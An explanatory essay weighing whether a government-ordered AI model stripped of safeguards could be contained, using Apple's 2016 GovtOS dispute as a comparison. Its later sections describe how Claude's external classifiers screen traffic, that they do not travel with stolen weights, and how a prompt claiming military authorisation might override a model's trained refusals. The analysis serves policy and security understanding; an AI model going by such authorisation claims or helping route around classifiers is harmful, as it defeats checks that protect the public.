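# Can a government-ordered AI model with its safeguards removed be contained? Apple's 2016 argument applied to AI

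## The 2016 iPhone order and the 2026 demand on Anthropic

A compelled build is a version of a product that a government orders its maker to create or supply. The best-known attempt to get one came in 2016, when the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) wanted Apple to write a weakened version of iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Apple refused, arguing among other things that such software could open any number of phones and that nobody could guarantee it would be used on only one. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, threatened to compel the AI company Anthropic to supply its Claude models without Anthropic's restrictions on their use. Whether Apple's argument applies equally well to this case depends a good deal on how an AI model differs from a phone's operating system.

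### Weights, servers and safeguards

Claude is a family of large language models, which are programs that take in and produce text. They can also carry out tasks on a computer when a user connects them to suitable tools. The developer trains such a model on enormous quantities of text, and the training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model.

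Most users never have the model's weights. They send requests to servers controlled by the developer or a partner company, which lets the company watch the traffic, block part of it or close an account. Someone who runs the weights on their own machines needs nothing further from the developer, and the developer cannot shut the model off. The Pentagon's use of Claude is closer to this second arrangement. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic only hands the model over, to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. After that, the company cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what military users type into it.

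Safeguards are whatever prevents harmful or forbidden uses of a model: its training, filters that run around it, rules about who gets access, and contract terms. A stripped build is a version of a model without some or all of these safeguards.

### San Bernardino, 2015–2016

In December 2015 attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had a warrant for an iPhone that one of them had used, but it did not have the passcode, and the phone would erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles asked a court to make Apple help under the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute on the orders that courts may issue. Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed the order the same day, without hearing from Apple. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*, Apple had to remove the erase function and the limit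 on guesses, and might have to write custom software to do so. A computer could then try one code after another. Apple later called the software GovtOS.

Apple responded publicly within hours with *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), which described the software as something the company did not have and considered too dangerous to create, and compared it to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks. The government filed a motion to compel on 19 February, and Apple moved to vacate the order on 25 February. Facebook, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies filed briefs supporting Apple in early March.

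The court never had to choose between them. On 21 March the government asked for a delay because an "outside party" might be able to open the phone without Apple. A week later it told the court that it had the data and withdrew its request, and on 29 March Pym vacated the order, which had stood for six weeks. No appeal court ruled on whether the government could make Apple write the software. Apple never wrote it, so the case gives no evidence on whether Apple and the FBI could have kept GovtOS to a single phone, and the two arguments have to be judged on their merits.

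### The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2025–2026

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Anthropic allowed these customers many uses that it forbids to the public, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

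The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the department that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth held that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. On 9 January 2026 he instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract to buy AI services, so the demand applied to AI suppliers generally from early on, and Anthropic was the company that refused it.

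Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to an account that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with it. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first treats the company as a risk and the second treats it as essential. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both on the day of the meeting, citing people familiar with it.

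Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, though he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help during those months. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on 3 March. The next day Under Secretary of War Emil Michael, whose memorandum supplied the reasons for the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

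Other suppliers did not hold out as Anthropic did, though the result was less one-sided than the Pentagon's clause suggests. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* noted that OpenAI amended its agreement with the department and claimed that the amended agreement prohibited domestic surveillance. Sceptics thought the wording was vague enough to permit it.

Anthropic filed cases in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had acted under two statutes. It has won in one and lost in the other.

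Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also found that the designation did not meet the terms of the procurement statute behind it, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. By then the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

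The other case went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law is much broader, covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided 2–1 on 25 September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for excluding Claude. Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that she thought the law was aimed at deceptive subversion and did not reach a contractor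 that openly enforces limits on its product. According to the same account, the majority said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the two rulings are compatible.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force in the meantime.

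### No known order for a stripped build

No government is publicly known to have formally ordered a company to produce an AI model with its safeguards removed. In the American dispute, the government only warned, at one meeting, that it might use the Defense Production Act. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon shut the company out instead of compelling it. Lin cited the warning as evidence of inconsistency, because a company essential to national security can hardly also be a saboteur. Neither court decided whether the government could have carried out the warning. The question of containment therefore concerns a power that the government has threatened to use but has not used. In that respect, the law stands roughly where it did after San Bernardino, except that in 2016 a judge had signed an order.

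It is also unclear what an order to Anthropic would have contained. Pym's order described changes to software, while the Pentagon's clause, read literally, changed a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy for military customers is purely contractual and that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it, so deleting the two prohibitions would not have changed Claude's weights. However, Hegseth publicly demanded "full, unrestricted access" to the models, and the D.C. Circuit gave weight to restrictions that Anthropic trains into them. An order covering those restrictions would have required a different model. The comparison with GovtOS is close in that case, but rather loose if the government wants only new contract terms.

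### Three meanings of "contained"

A compelled build is contained if nobody uses it beyond what the order authorised. People who disagree about whether containment is possible may be thinking of different things.

Containment may mean preventing anyone from copying the file, which is a security problem. The model's weights would stay on the machines where the government and its contractors run them. In Apple's case, the weakened iOS would never leave the room where engineers load it onto the phone.

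They may mean that nobody else gets to use the ability. This is harder to ensure, because the ability can spread even if the file stays where it is. An official with a valid login might use the model for something the order doesn't cover. Outsiders might remove the safeguards from another model, or train their own model on the stripped model's answers, which is called distillation. Containing the file matters less if people can easily get the same ability elsewhere.

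Or they may mean that the government will not return with a second phone or ask for next year's model, and that other governments will not make the same demand. Whether the order is repeated depends on law, politics and how easily the maker could comply a second time, not on locks and guards.

Apple's message of February 2016 gave three warnings without distinguishing between them. It said that the software could fall into the wrong hands, that the technique could be used repeatedly on any number of devices, and that the order would set a dangerous precedent. The warnings support one another, but one can be right while another is wrong, as the San Bernardino case shows. Apple never wrote GovtOS, so there was no file to steal, but an outside party turned out to be able to open the phone anyway. Because the government withdrew, nobody learned whether a second order would have followed the first.

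There is a particular reason to expect repeated orders for an AI model such as Claude, which does not change once it is in service. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one. When Anthropic pointed out that it has no remote switch for models already delivered, the D.C. Circuit's majority answered, in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber" and must depend on the company for each new version. The judges were explaining why Anthropic might pose a risk to its customer, but the same dependence applies to a model with its safeguards removed. A military that had compelled Anthropic to supply one would soon want its successor and would have to go back to the company to get it.

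## Apple's argument and the government's reply

The US District Court for the Central District of California's three-page *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016), which Apple fought, set three fairly exact requirements for GovtOS. The software had to bypass or disable the automatic erasure of data, whether or not the phone's user had switched that feature on. It had to accept passcodes electronically, through the phone's port, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or some other connection, so that nobody would have to type them by hand. And it could not deliberately add any delay between the FBI's guesses beyond what the phone's hardware caused.

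The court also described one way to meet these requirements. Apple could supply a signed software file that would load into the phone's temporary memory and run from there, leaving the installed iOS and the user's data untouched. Apple would code the file with the phone's unique identifier so that it would run only on that phone. The file could be loaded at a government facility or at one of Apple's. If Apple loaded it at its own facility, it would give the FBI remote access to the phone, and the FBI would send passcode guesses from its own computer. Apple could also use a different method if the government agreed to it.

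GovtOS would not have decrypted any data, so the FBI would still have had to guess the passcode, and to do so on the phone itself. Perino (2016), technical director of the FBI's Cryptologic and Electronic Analysis Unit, explained why in *Declaration of Stacey Perino*. An iPhone encrypts its data with a key that combines the user's passcode with a 256-bit number, which the manufacturer fuses into the processor. Apple keeps no record of that number, and no software can read it directly. Copying the phone's memory to a supercomputer and guessing there would be infeasible, because the 256-bit number would have to be guessed as well as the passcode.

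### How long the guessing takes

Without the erasure and the added delays, the time to try every passcode is the number of possible codes multiplied by the time for one guess. Apple's security guide gives the time for one guess as about 80 milliseconds. Apple deliberately set that time by making the phone repeat a slow calculation for each guess. GovtOS could not have skipped the calculation, because the phone uses it to turn a passcode into the decryption key.

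| Passcode | Possible codes | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 10,000 | about 13 minutes |
| Six digits | 1,000,000 | about 22 hours |
| Six random lower-case letters and digits | about 2.2 billion | about 5½ years |

On average, the right code is found after trying half the possibilities. The San Bernardino phone used a four-digit code, so at this rate GovtOS would have opened it within 15 minutes. Perino more cautiously told the court that 10,000 guesses would probably take less than a day, depending on how Apple configured the software. The two figures are compatible, since a full day would allow more than eight seconds per guess. If each guess took that long, trying every six-digit code would take about 100 days.

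Apple's public letter warned that the software could unlock any iPhone "in someone's physical possession", so GovtOS would have been no use to a hacker who didn't have the phone. But "any" is too strong, because the passcode would still have to be guessed. Apple also wrote of trying millions of combinations "with the speed of a modern computer", but the attached computer only supplies the guesses. The phone has to check them, at twelve or thirteen a second. At that rate, trying every passcode of ten random letters and digits would take about nine million years. People seldom choose random codes, and a guesser who started with common words and dates would often beat the times in the table. Still, the comparison with a master key is misleading, because a master key opens the lock at once, whereas GovtOS would only have let its holder keep guessing. Trying every four-digit code would have taken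 about thirteen minutes, but a good passcode would still have protected the phone.

### The argument in five premises

Apple raised several legal objections to the order, among them that the All Writs Act did not authorise it and that forcing a company to write code was compelled speech. They have no bearing on whether Apple and the FBI could have contained GovtOS. The argument about containment is spread across Apple's letter, its motion and the declarations of its staff. Put in order, it has five premises:

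1. Apple can make the software.
2. Once the software exists, adapting it to other iPhones takes little work.
3. Governments will want it again.
4. Apple cannot guard it for ever.
5. If Apple loses control of it, every iPhone user is less safe.

Apple concluded that it should not make the software at all. Its argument supports that conclusion only if the expected harm outweighs the value of the evidence on the phones. The US Department of Justice gave the government's fullest answer on 10 March 2016 in its *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), which relied on Perino for its technical claims.

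### Making the software

Neither side doubted that Apple could do the work. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's manager of user privacy, estimated in his first declaration that it would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, according to Business Insider's *How Apple would build 'GovtOS' if the FBI wins*. The US Department of Justice accepted that estimate and compared those few employees with Apple's workforce of more than 100,000.

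The two sides disagreed about how new the software would be. Apple argued in its motion, quoted in Fortune (2016), that no existing operating system could do what the government wanted, and that Apple would have to write new code instead of just disabling features. Perino replied that much of the code already existed. The boot ROM, which holds the first code a phone runs when switched on, had a flaw in the iPhone 3GS and iPhone 4 that let people load software Apple had not approved. The FBI had built a tool that used the flaw to guess passcodes from the phone's temporary memory, without delays or data erasure. Cellebrite, a forensic equipment maker, sold a similar tool. Apple fixed the flaw in the iPhone 4S in 2011, and from that model on the tools could not get into a locked phone.

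The guessing program still worked on some newer devices. The FBI tested a publicly available version on an iPhone 6 Plus that testers had already "jailbroken", or modified to accept unapproved software. After minor changes, the program found the passcode. It also ran on a jailbroken iPad Air 2, but the tablet imposed its delays between guesses and would most likely have erased itself.

Neuenschwander answered that Apple would save no time by starting from other people's code, because it would have to audit all of it first. He was probably right about the schedule, but Perino's evidence also matters for containment. The guessing code was not the scarce part of GovtOS. Programs that guess iPhone passcodes were already circulating in 2016, but the San Bernardino phone stayed locked because none of them had Apple's approval.

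### Identifier and signature

Apple approves software through code signing, which adds a cryptographic signature that a device requires before it will run the software. Apple computes each signature with a private key that it keeps secret. Every iPhone carries the matching public key in its boot ROM, where no later software can alter it. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. When the phone starts, each piece of software checks the signature on the next piece before running it.

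The same system can tie software to a single phone. Perino described what happens when someone installs or restores iOS:

1. The phone sends Apple's installation server its ECID, a number unique to its processor. With it go digital fingerprints of the software to be installed and a random number that the phone will accept only once.
2. The server puts together the software package and signs it, with all of these values included in what it signs.
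3. The phone checks the signature, and checks that the ECID and the random number are its own. If anything fails to match, it does not load the software.

Altering the software afterwards, or swapping in another phone's ECID, makes the signature invalid. The random number stops people from reusing an old package. Perino suggested that Apple could also write the San Bernardino phone's ECID into GovtOS itself, so that the program would shut down on any other device.

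The US Department of Justice concluded that if criminals somehow broke into Apple and stole GovtOS, they could use it only to unlock the San Bernardino phone, which the FBI had. Signing GovtOS would not reveal Apple's signing key either, just as signing each public release of iOS does not.

Neuenschwander replied five days later in a second declaration, which Apple's lawyers filed with the *Supplemental Declaration of Nicola T. Hanna* (2016). He called Perino's account of the process inaccurate. Apple writes one operating system for each phone model, not a separate one for each of hundreds of millions of phones, and the signature becomes specific to a device only at installation. Once GovtOS existed, moving it to another phone of the same model would probably take Apple or "a malicious actor with sufficient access" minutes.

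The two engineers contradict each other less than their tone suggests, because they had different thieves in mind. Perino's thief has only the file, which is useless to them because GovtOS runs on one phone in the FBI's custody and any attempt to change that invalidates the signature. Neuenschwander's thief can also get Apple's systems to sign software, so they could replace the ECID, have the new version signed, and guess passcodes on any iPhone 5C they could get.

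GovtOS could allow more of the people with access to Apple's signing process to misuse it. Some might not need GovtOS, because they could have spyware signed or adapt one of the guessing programs already in circulation. But to get a home-made operating system signed, an intruder would have to write one that works and get it past everyone at Apple who reviews what the company signs. If GovtOS existed, Apple would already have written, tested and approved the dangerous software, and would have a procedure for signing it phone by phone. An employee who could not write iOS code might then do a great deal of damage by adding one more ECID to a list. This seems to be the best case for Apple's second premise, and it depends much more on the procedure around the file than on the file itself.

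The government's position also has a weakness, because a stolen GovtOS is unusable only while phones check signatures properly. The flaw in the iPhone 3GS and iPhone 4 shows that such checks can fail, and Apple could not repair it in phones already sold because it was in the boot ROM. Perino knew of no published way to get past the check on a locked iPhone 5C. Neuenschwander reasonably objected that published methods alone don't show much, since many firms and criminals look for unpublished ones. But anyone who had such a method could use it to load the existing guessing tools, so a stolen GovtOS would mostly save them some engineering.

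Apple also overstated how widely GovtOS would work on other iPhone models. Neuenschwander's estimate of a few minutes applies to phones of the same model. According to Perino, a separate controller called the Secure Enclave handles the delays and the erasure in the newer devices that the FBI tested. Software written for the iPhone 5C would presumably have needed more work to run on those devices, though Apple's engineers would have been well placed to do it.

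### Phones already waiting

Apple predicted that governments would want GovtOS again, and other investigators had already said so. BrokeAndBroker's *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate* (2016) reprints the introduction to Apple's motion, in which Apple pointed out that the federal government had applications for similar orders pending in other courts. Apple also cited press interviews in which local officials counted the phones they wanted opened. Manhattan's district attorney, Cyrus Vance, had between 155 and 160, and officials in Sacramento had well over 100. None of the cases Apple cited here involved terrorism. According to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016), Apple told the court that repeated demands would force it to employ people full time in what amounted to a "hacking" department.

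The US Department of Justice argued that the court should ignore these officials, though it did not claim that they would go away. Under the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *United States v. New York Telephone Co.*, a judge weighs the burden of the particular order, and the Court in that case upheld an order although it could foresee that the telephone company would receive more like it. The government said that future costs were guesswork and that later courts could compensate Apple for them. It added that Apple was used to this kind of work, having handled 27,000 law enforcement requests about devices in the first half of 2015 and provided data in about 60% of them.

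This may be good law, but it doesn't answer the factual claim that more orders would follow, and the government in effect conceded that they were likely. Apple's reply brief of 15 March quoted the FBI's director, James Comey, who had told Congress two weeks earlier that the question went "far beyond phones or far beyond any case". Of Apple's five premises, this claim had the best evidence at the time. It is less clear whether foreign governments would have followed, and the two sides disagreed sharply about it.

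Repeated demand also affects whether Apple could have deleted GovtOS after using it. For one phone, the safest course would be to write the software, use it once and destroy every copy. But with a few hundred phones waiting, and two to four weeks of work for each new version, Apple would have had good reason to keep the software and the people who knew how to run it.

### "If Apple can guard them, it can guard this"

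The government first replied on security that the software could stay with Apple. The US Department of Justice's *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc* (2016) had already stated on 19 February that Apple could keep custody of GovtOS throughout and never had to give it to the government. The March brief described software running on one iPhone inside Apple's headquarters. The order itself was less strict. It allowed this arrangement, with remote access, but it also allowed Apple to hand the FBI a signed file, and it listed a government facility first among the places where the software might be loaded. Still, the government had committed itself to the stricter reading in two filings, and Apple could have held it to that.

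The most effective argument in the brief was that Apple already guards the iOS source code and signing key, which Apple's lawyers had called the company's most confidential trade secrets. The US Department of Justice called these the keys to the kingdom and wrote, "If Apple can guard them, it can guard this." A thief with the signing key could make iPhones accept anything, but could do very little with GovtOS alone, because it is useless without the key. The department therefore reasoned that if Apple's defences are good enough for the key, they ought to be good enough for GovtOS.

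This answer to the fear of theft from outside is hard to fault. Apple's motion said that criminals and hackers would regard the code as "a major prize" and try to steal it (Tucker and Abdollah, 2016, *Apple asks judge to vacate order on locked iPhone*). The signing key would surely be a bigger prize, and no one in the case suggested that it had ever leaked. The government could also point out that Apple had for years used dedicated staff and equipment to extract data from locked iPhones running older versions of iOS. Apple conceded that it lost no intellectual property when its employees had to testify about this work in court.

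The argument is weaker against misuse from inside. Apple can keep a signing key secret by locking it away where no employee handles it. But GovtOS would be useful only if people used it, and each time somebody would have to receive a request, confirm that it was genuine, enter an ECID and have the result signed. Somebody might be able to abuse that process without stealing the key, for example by forging a court order or bribing an employee who was in debt. The comparison with the signing key therefore shows that Apple could probably keep the file from being copied, but not whether it could prevent misuse of the service.

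Susan Landau, a cybersecurity researcher, made a related point in written testimony for a House Judiciary Committee hearing on 1 March 2016. Apple filed the testimony with its reply, among the exhibits that Hanna listed. Landau argued that routine use raises the risk of theft. A few senior engineers can handle a single exceptional job while watching one another. When the job is done every day, more people need access, the checks become a formality, and an outsider has time to learn how the process works and whom to approach.

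Even a small risk per use of GovtOS could add up over many uses. Suppose that each use carried a small chance *p* of a leak or an abuse, independent of the other uses. The chance of at least one in *n* uses is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in a thousand, a figure chosen only for illustration, the risk is 0.1% for a single phone, about 23% for the 260 or so phones waiting in Manhattan and Sacramento, and about 63% for a thousand phones. The true value of *p* is unknown, and it could fall as the organisation gains experience, adds audits and requires two people to approve each step. Apple's years of extracting data from older phones are some evidence that this can happen. But the process would have to become much safer with repetition just to keep the total risk from growing.

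Neuenschwander warned that criminals might threaten or coerce the designers of GovtOS if they learned their identities, and noted that intelligence agencies often classify the names of employees with access to this kind of material. *The OPM Hack Proves FBiOS Can't Be Kept Safe* (2016), a post on the blog emptywheel, observed that classification had recently offered little protection. Hackers had broken into the databases of the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, and taken records on more than 22 million people. Those included employees of private companies who held security clearances, so China, which the blog held responsible, could use the records to identify people to pressure. The breach does not prove that anyone would have targeted Apple's engineers, but it suggests that moving GovtOS into a classified programme would not have removed the risk to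 them.

A footnote in the government's brief is at odds with the brief's technical assurances, all of which assume that only Apple can sign the software. In it, the US Department of Justice said it had not asked for the source code and signing key because it thought Apple would like that even less, but that handing them over might be an alternative if Apple preferred to spare its programmers the work. The government could then, in principle, have written and signed its own software for any iPhone, although Apple doubted that outsiders would know enough about iOS to do so. If the government had the key, the ECID would restrict only people without it.

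Nobody could have proved the claim "cannot guard it for ever" in 2016, and later leaks of hacking tools from government agencies are more relevant to it than anything in these filings. Apple's argument required only that the total chance of losing the tool, across all the phones investigators would send, be large compared with the benefit. This weaker premise is plausible, though mainly because of the risk from insiders and the repeated use of the tool.

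### Who would be harmed

Apple warned in its motion that criminals and foreign agents could gain access to millions of iPhones. The US Department of Justice replied that most of the cybercrime Apple described involves breaking into networks, whereas GovtOS would affect only a phone that somebody was holding. The FBI had to recover the attacker's phone before it could have any use for the software.

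The government was right about this, and it narrows the harm considerably. If GovtOS leaked along with the means to sign it, the people at risk would be those who use a short passcode and lose their phones to someone else, such as a thief, a border guard or the police of an authoritarian state. The harm would still be serious, since protection against remote attackers does little for a dissident under arrest. But far fewer people would be at risk than the hundreds of millions of users, most of whom will never have a phone in hostile hands.

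Neuenschwander warned more broadly that a vulnerability in the iPhone's most security-critical software can expose all users at once. A compromise of the signing process would do this, because whoever controlled it could pass off spyware as a genuine version of iOS. The phone's checks would accept it, however long the owner's passcode was.

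## What removing an AI model's safeguards can mean

Apple and the FBI argued about a single object, a piece of software that Apple had yet to write. A demand for Claude without restrictions is less definite. Several different things keep an AI model from serving forbidden uses, and a company could remove some of them without making a new model. From lightest to heaviest, a government might demand any of the following:

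1. The developer drops terms from its contract with the customer.
2. The developer or the customer changes the standing instructions that the model receives along with every request.
3. Whoever runs the model switches off its external classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests or answers and block or reroute some of them.
4. The developer supplies a helpful-only model, meaning one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.
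5. The developer trains the model further, to give it knowledge or skills that were left out.

Anything an order creates may be one more thing to guard. It could be a permission, a text, an access setting or a new set of weights, and some of these are more dangerous to lose than others.

### Contract terms

The day after Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguished a demand for new contract terms from a demand that Anthropic retrain the model. Rozenshtein expected the government to argue that dropping contract terms leaves the product unchanged, with the same weights and capabilities. Anthropic could answer that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without those terms, so the government would in effect be asking for a new product.

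A court might have to choose between these descriptions to decide whether the statute applies. The government's description is the right one for judging containment. Dropping the terms gives officials permission to use Claude in new ways, but a thief who copied the amended contract would gain no new way to use it. Officials could still abuse the permission. But Anthropic cannot see what military users type into the model, so an official willing to ignore the contract could have done the same things before, and the order would mainly affect people who follow the rules.

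A new contract might also achieve less than the Pentagon hoped, because it would not change what Anthropic has trained the model to refuse. The refusals that the D.C. Circuit's majority counted against Claude would continue even if the contract allowed every lawful use.

### Standing instructions

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written in ordinary text, that the model reads before the user's request. It can set the model's role, its tone and the subjects it should handle with care. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer website, and without any system prompt through the API, the interface other companies' programs use to send requests. It found that the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

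Anthropic also uses the system prompt to fix problems in a model's behavior. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its report on testing before their June release, says the new model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely addressed this by rewriting the claude.ai prompt, and left a more lasting fix to the training of later models. Deleting the relevant instructions from the prompt removes this kind of safeguard. Customers who build on the API write their own system prompts, so many of them never had Anthropic's safety instructions.

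Deleting a paragraph leaves a shorter text that would be of little use to a thief. A text written to overcome the model's trained refusals would be more useful. Suppose a government and a developer wrote a prompt saying that the model's users were authorised military staff, and it reliably got the model to do things it otherwise refuses. The prompt might then work for anyone who pasted it into a request to the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, gives some reason to take this seriously, because it reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Still, a leaked prompt is a fairly weak tool, since a developer can look for the text and block it on its own servers, and the next model may not respond to it in the same way.

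### External classifiers: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how much a model's safeguards can depend on programs outside the model. Anthropic launched both on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. They have the same weights, but Mythos 5 runs without some of the new classifiers used with Fable 5.

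The new classifiers look for four kinds of request:

- **Cybersecurity.** They cover writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software, and also the other steps of an attack, such as reconnaissance and moving through a network.
- **Biology and chemistry.** Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5 it widened the net to most requests in these subjects.
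- **Distillation.** They look for large-scale attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers.
- **Building frontier AI.** They cover work such as large-scale training systems and the design of AI chips, and leave most AI research alone.

The cyber safeguard works in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic. The probe is a detector trained to recognise certain patterns in activations, the intermediate numbers a language model computes while processing text. If the probe flags a conversation as suspicious, a second language model checks it, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

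In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 then answers instead, and the user gets a notice. A program using the standard API gets a refusal labeled with a category of reason, unless its developer has set up another model to answer.

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The figure is low because most people never ask about these subjects. For those who do, the classifiers trigger nearly all the time. In the ExploitBench test, a model tries to build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%. The flag came after an average of 27 turns out of a permitted 300, so the model could do a good deal of work before being blocked.

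The classifiers also catch harmless work. Anthropic tuned them cautiously to release the model sooner, and thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of biology questions that trigger the switch to Opus 4.8 as sometimes comically broad. A government laboratory working on vaccines would have an ordinary reason to want the biology classifiers off. Someone who demands the removal of safeguards may not want to do harm, and the same is true of those who wanted the phones in Manhattan and Sacramento unlocked.

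Another of Anthropic's tests shows what a user gains when the cyber classifiers are off. Anthropic gave each model crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of the real browser's defences removed, and asked for a working exploit. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4%. Opus 4.8, the model that answers when Fable 5's classifiers trigger, succeeded in 8.8%. A member of the public and a vetted defender may thus be sending requests to the same weights, with the defender getting working exploits about ten times as often.

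### An access setting is easy to reverse

The two customers differ in an access setting, a record that a certain account may use the model without certain checks. Anthropic can adjust this setting by customer and by subject. It lifts the cyber safeguards for its cyber partners, and it planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards on. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models with strong cyber abilities and gives unrestricted access only to vetted researchers, government partners and companies.

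An order to switch off classifiers for a government department would create one more setting of this kind. An intruder who stole a login could then use the less restricted model. This risk is real, since unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class. But the intruder would not have the weights, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the account.

In June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. It began restoring access on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. Anthropic could withdraw the models from all their users at once, which nobody can do with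 a file that people have already downloaded. But it could not separate permitted from forbidden users at short notice, because how well an access setting works depends on how well the developer knows who is using each account.

### The classifiers do not travel with the weights

Anyone who stole the weights behind Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5, because the new classifiers are not part of the weights file. Anthropic therefore names theft of the weights as one way a well-resourced state could gain access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards.

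The iPhone's passcode limits and automatic erasure, by contrast, were part of iOS, so a stolen copy of iOS would have included them. The weakened version would have been a second, more dangerous file. With Fable 5, the dangerous file already exists, because the safe product is the model's weights with other programs running alongside them. If Anthropic were ordered to switch off the classifiers on its own servers, it would still have the same weights to protect.

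If the order also required Anthropic to deliver the weights to machines that the government or its contractors run, there would be a second copy in another location, and the customer would decide whether to run the classifiers at all. The delivery itself would create that risk, even if the government promised to keep every classifier on. The Pentagon's existing arrangement already involves handing models over.

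### Helpful-only models

Mythos 5 still refuses some requests without its classifiers, because Anthropic trains its models to do so and that training is in the weights. In the September tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests to write code or operate a computer about as often as other recent Claude models. The September card's wording can mislead, because Anthropic describes both Mythos 5.1 and the helpful-only version in adjoining paragraphs as having no safeguards, although only the helpful-only version lacks the training to refuse.

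Removing a model's trained refusals changes its weights and so produces a different file. In that respect it closely resembles making GovtOS. But Apple told its customers in 2016 that the software the FBI wanted did not exist. Anthropic could not say that about a Claude with its refusals removed, because it makes such models for its own tests.

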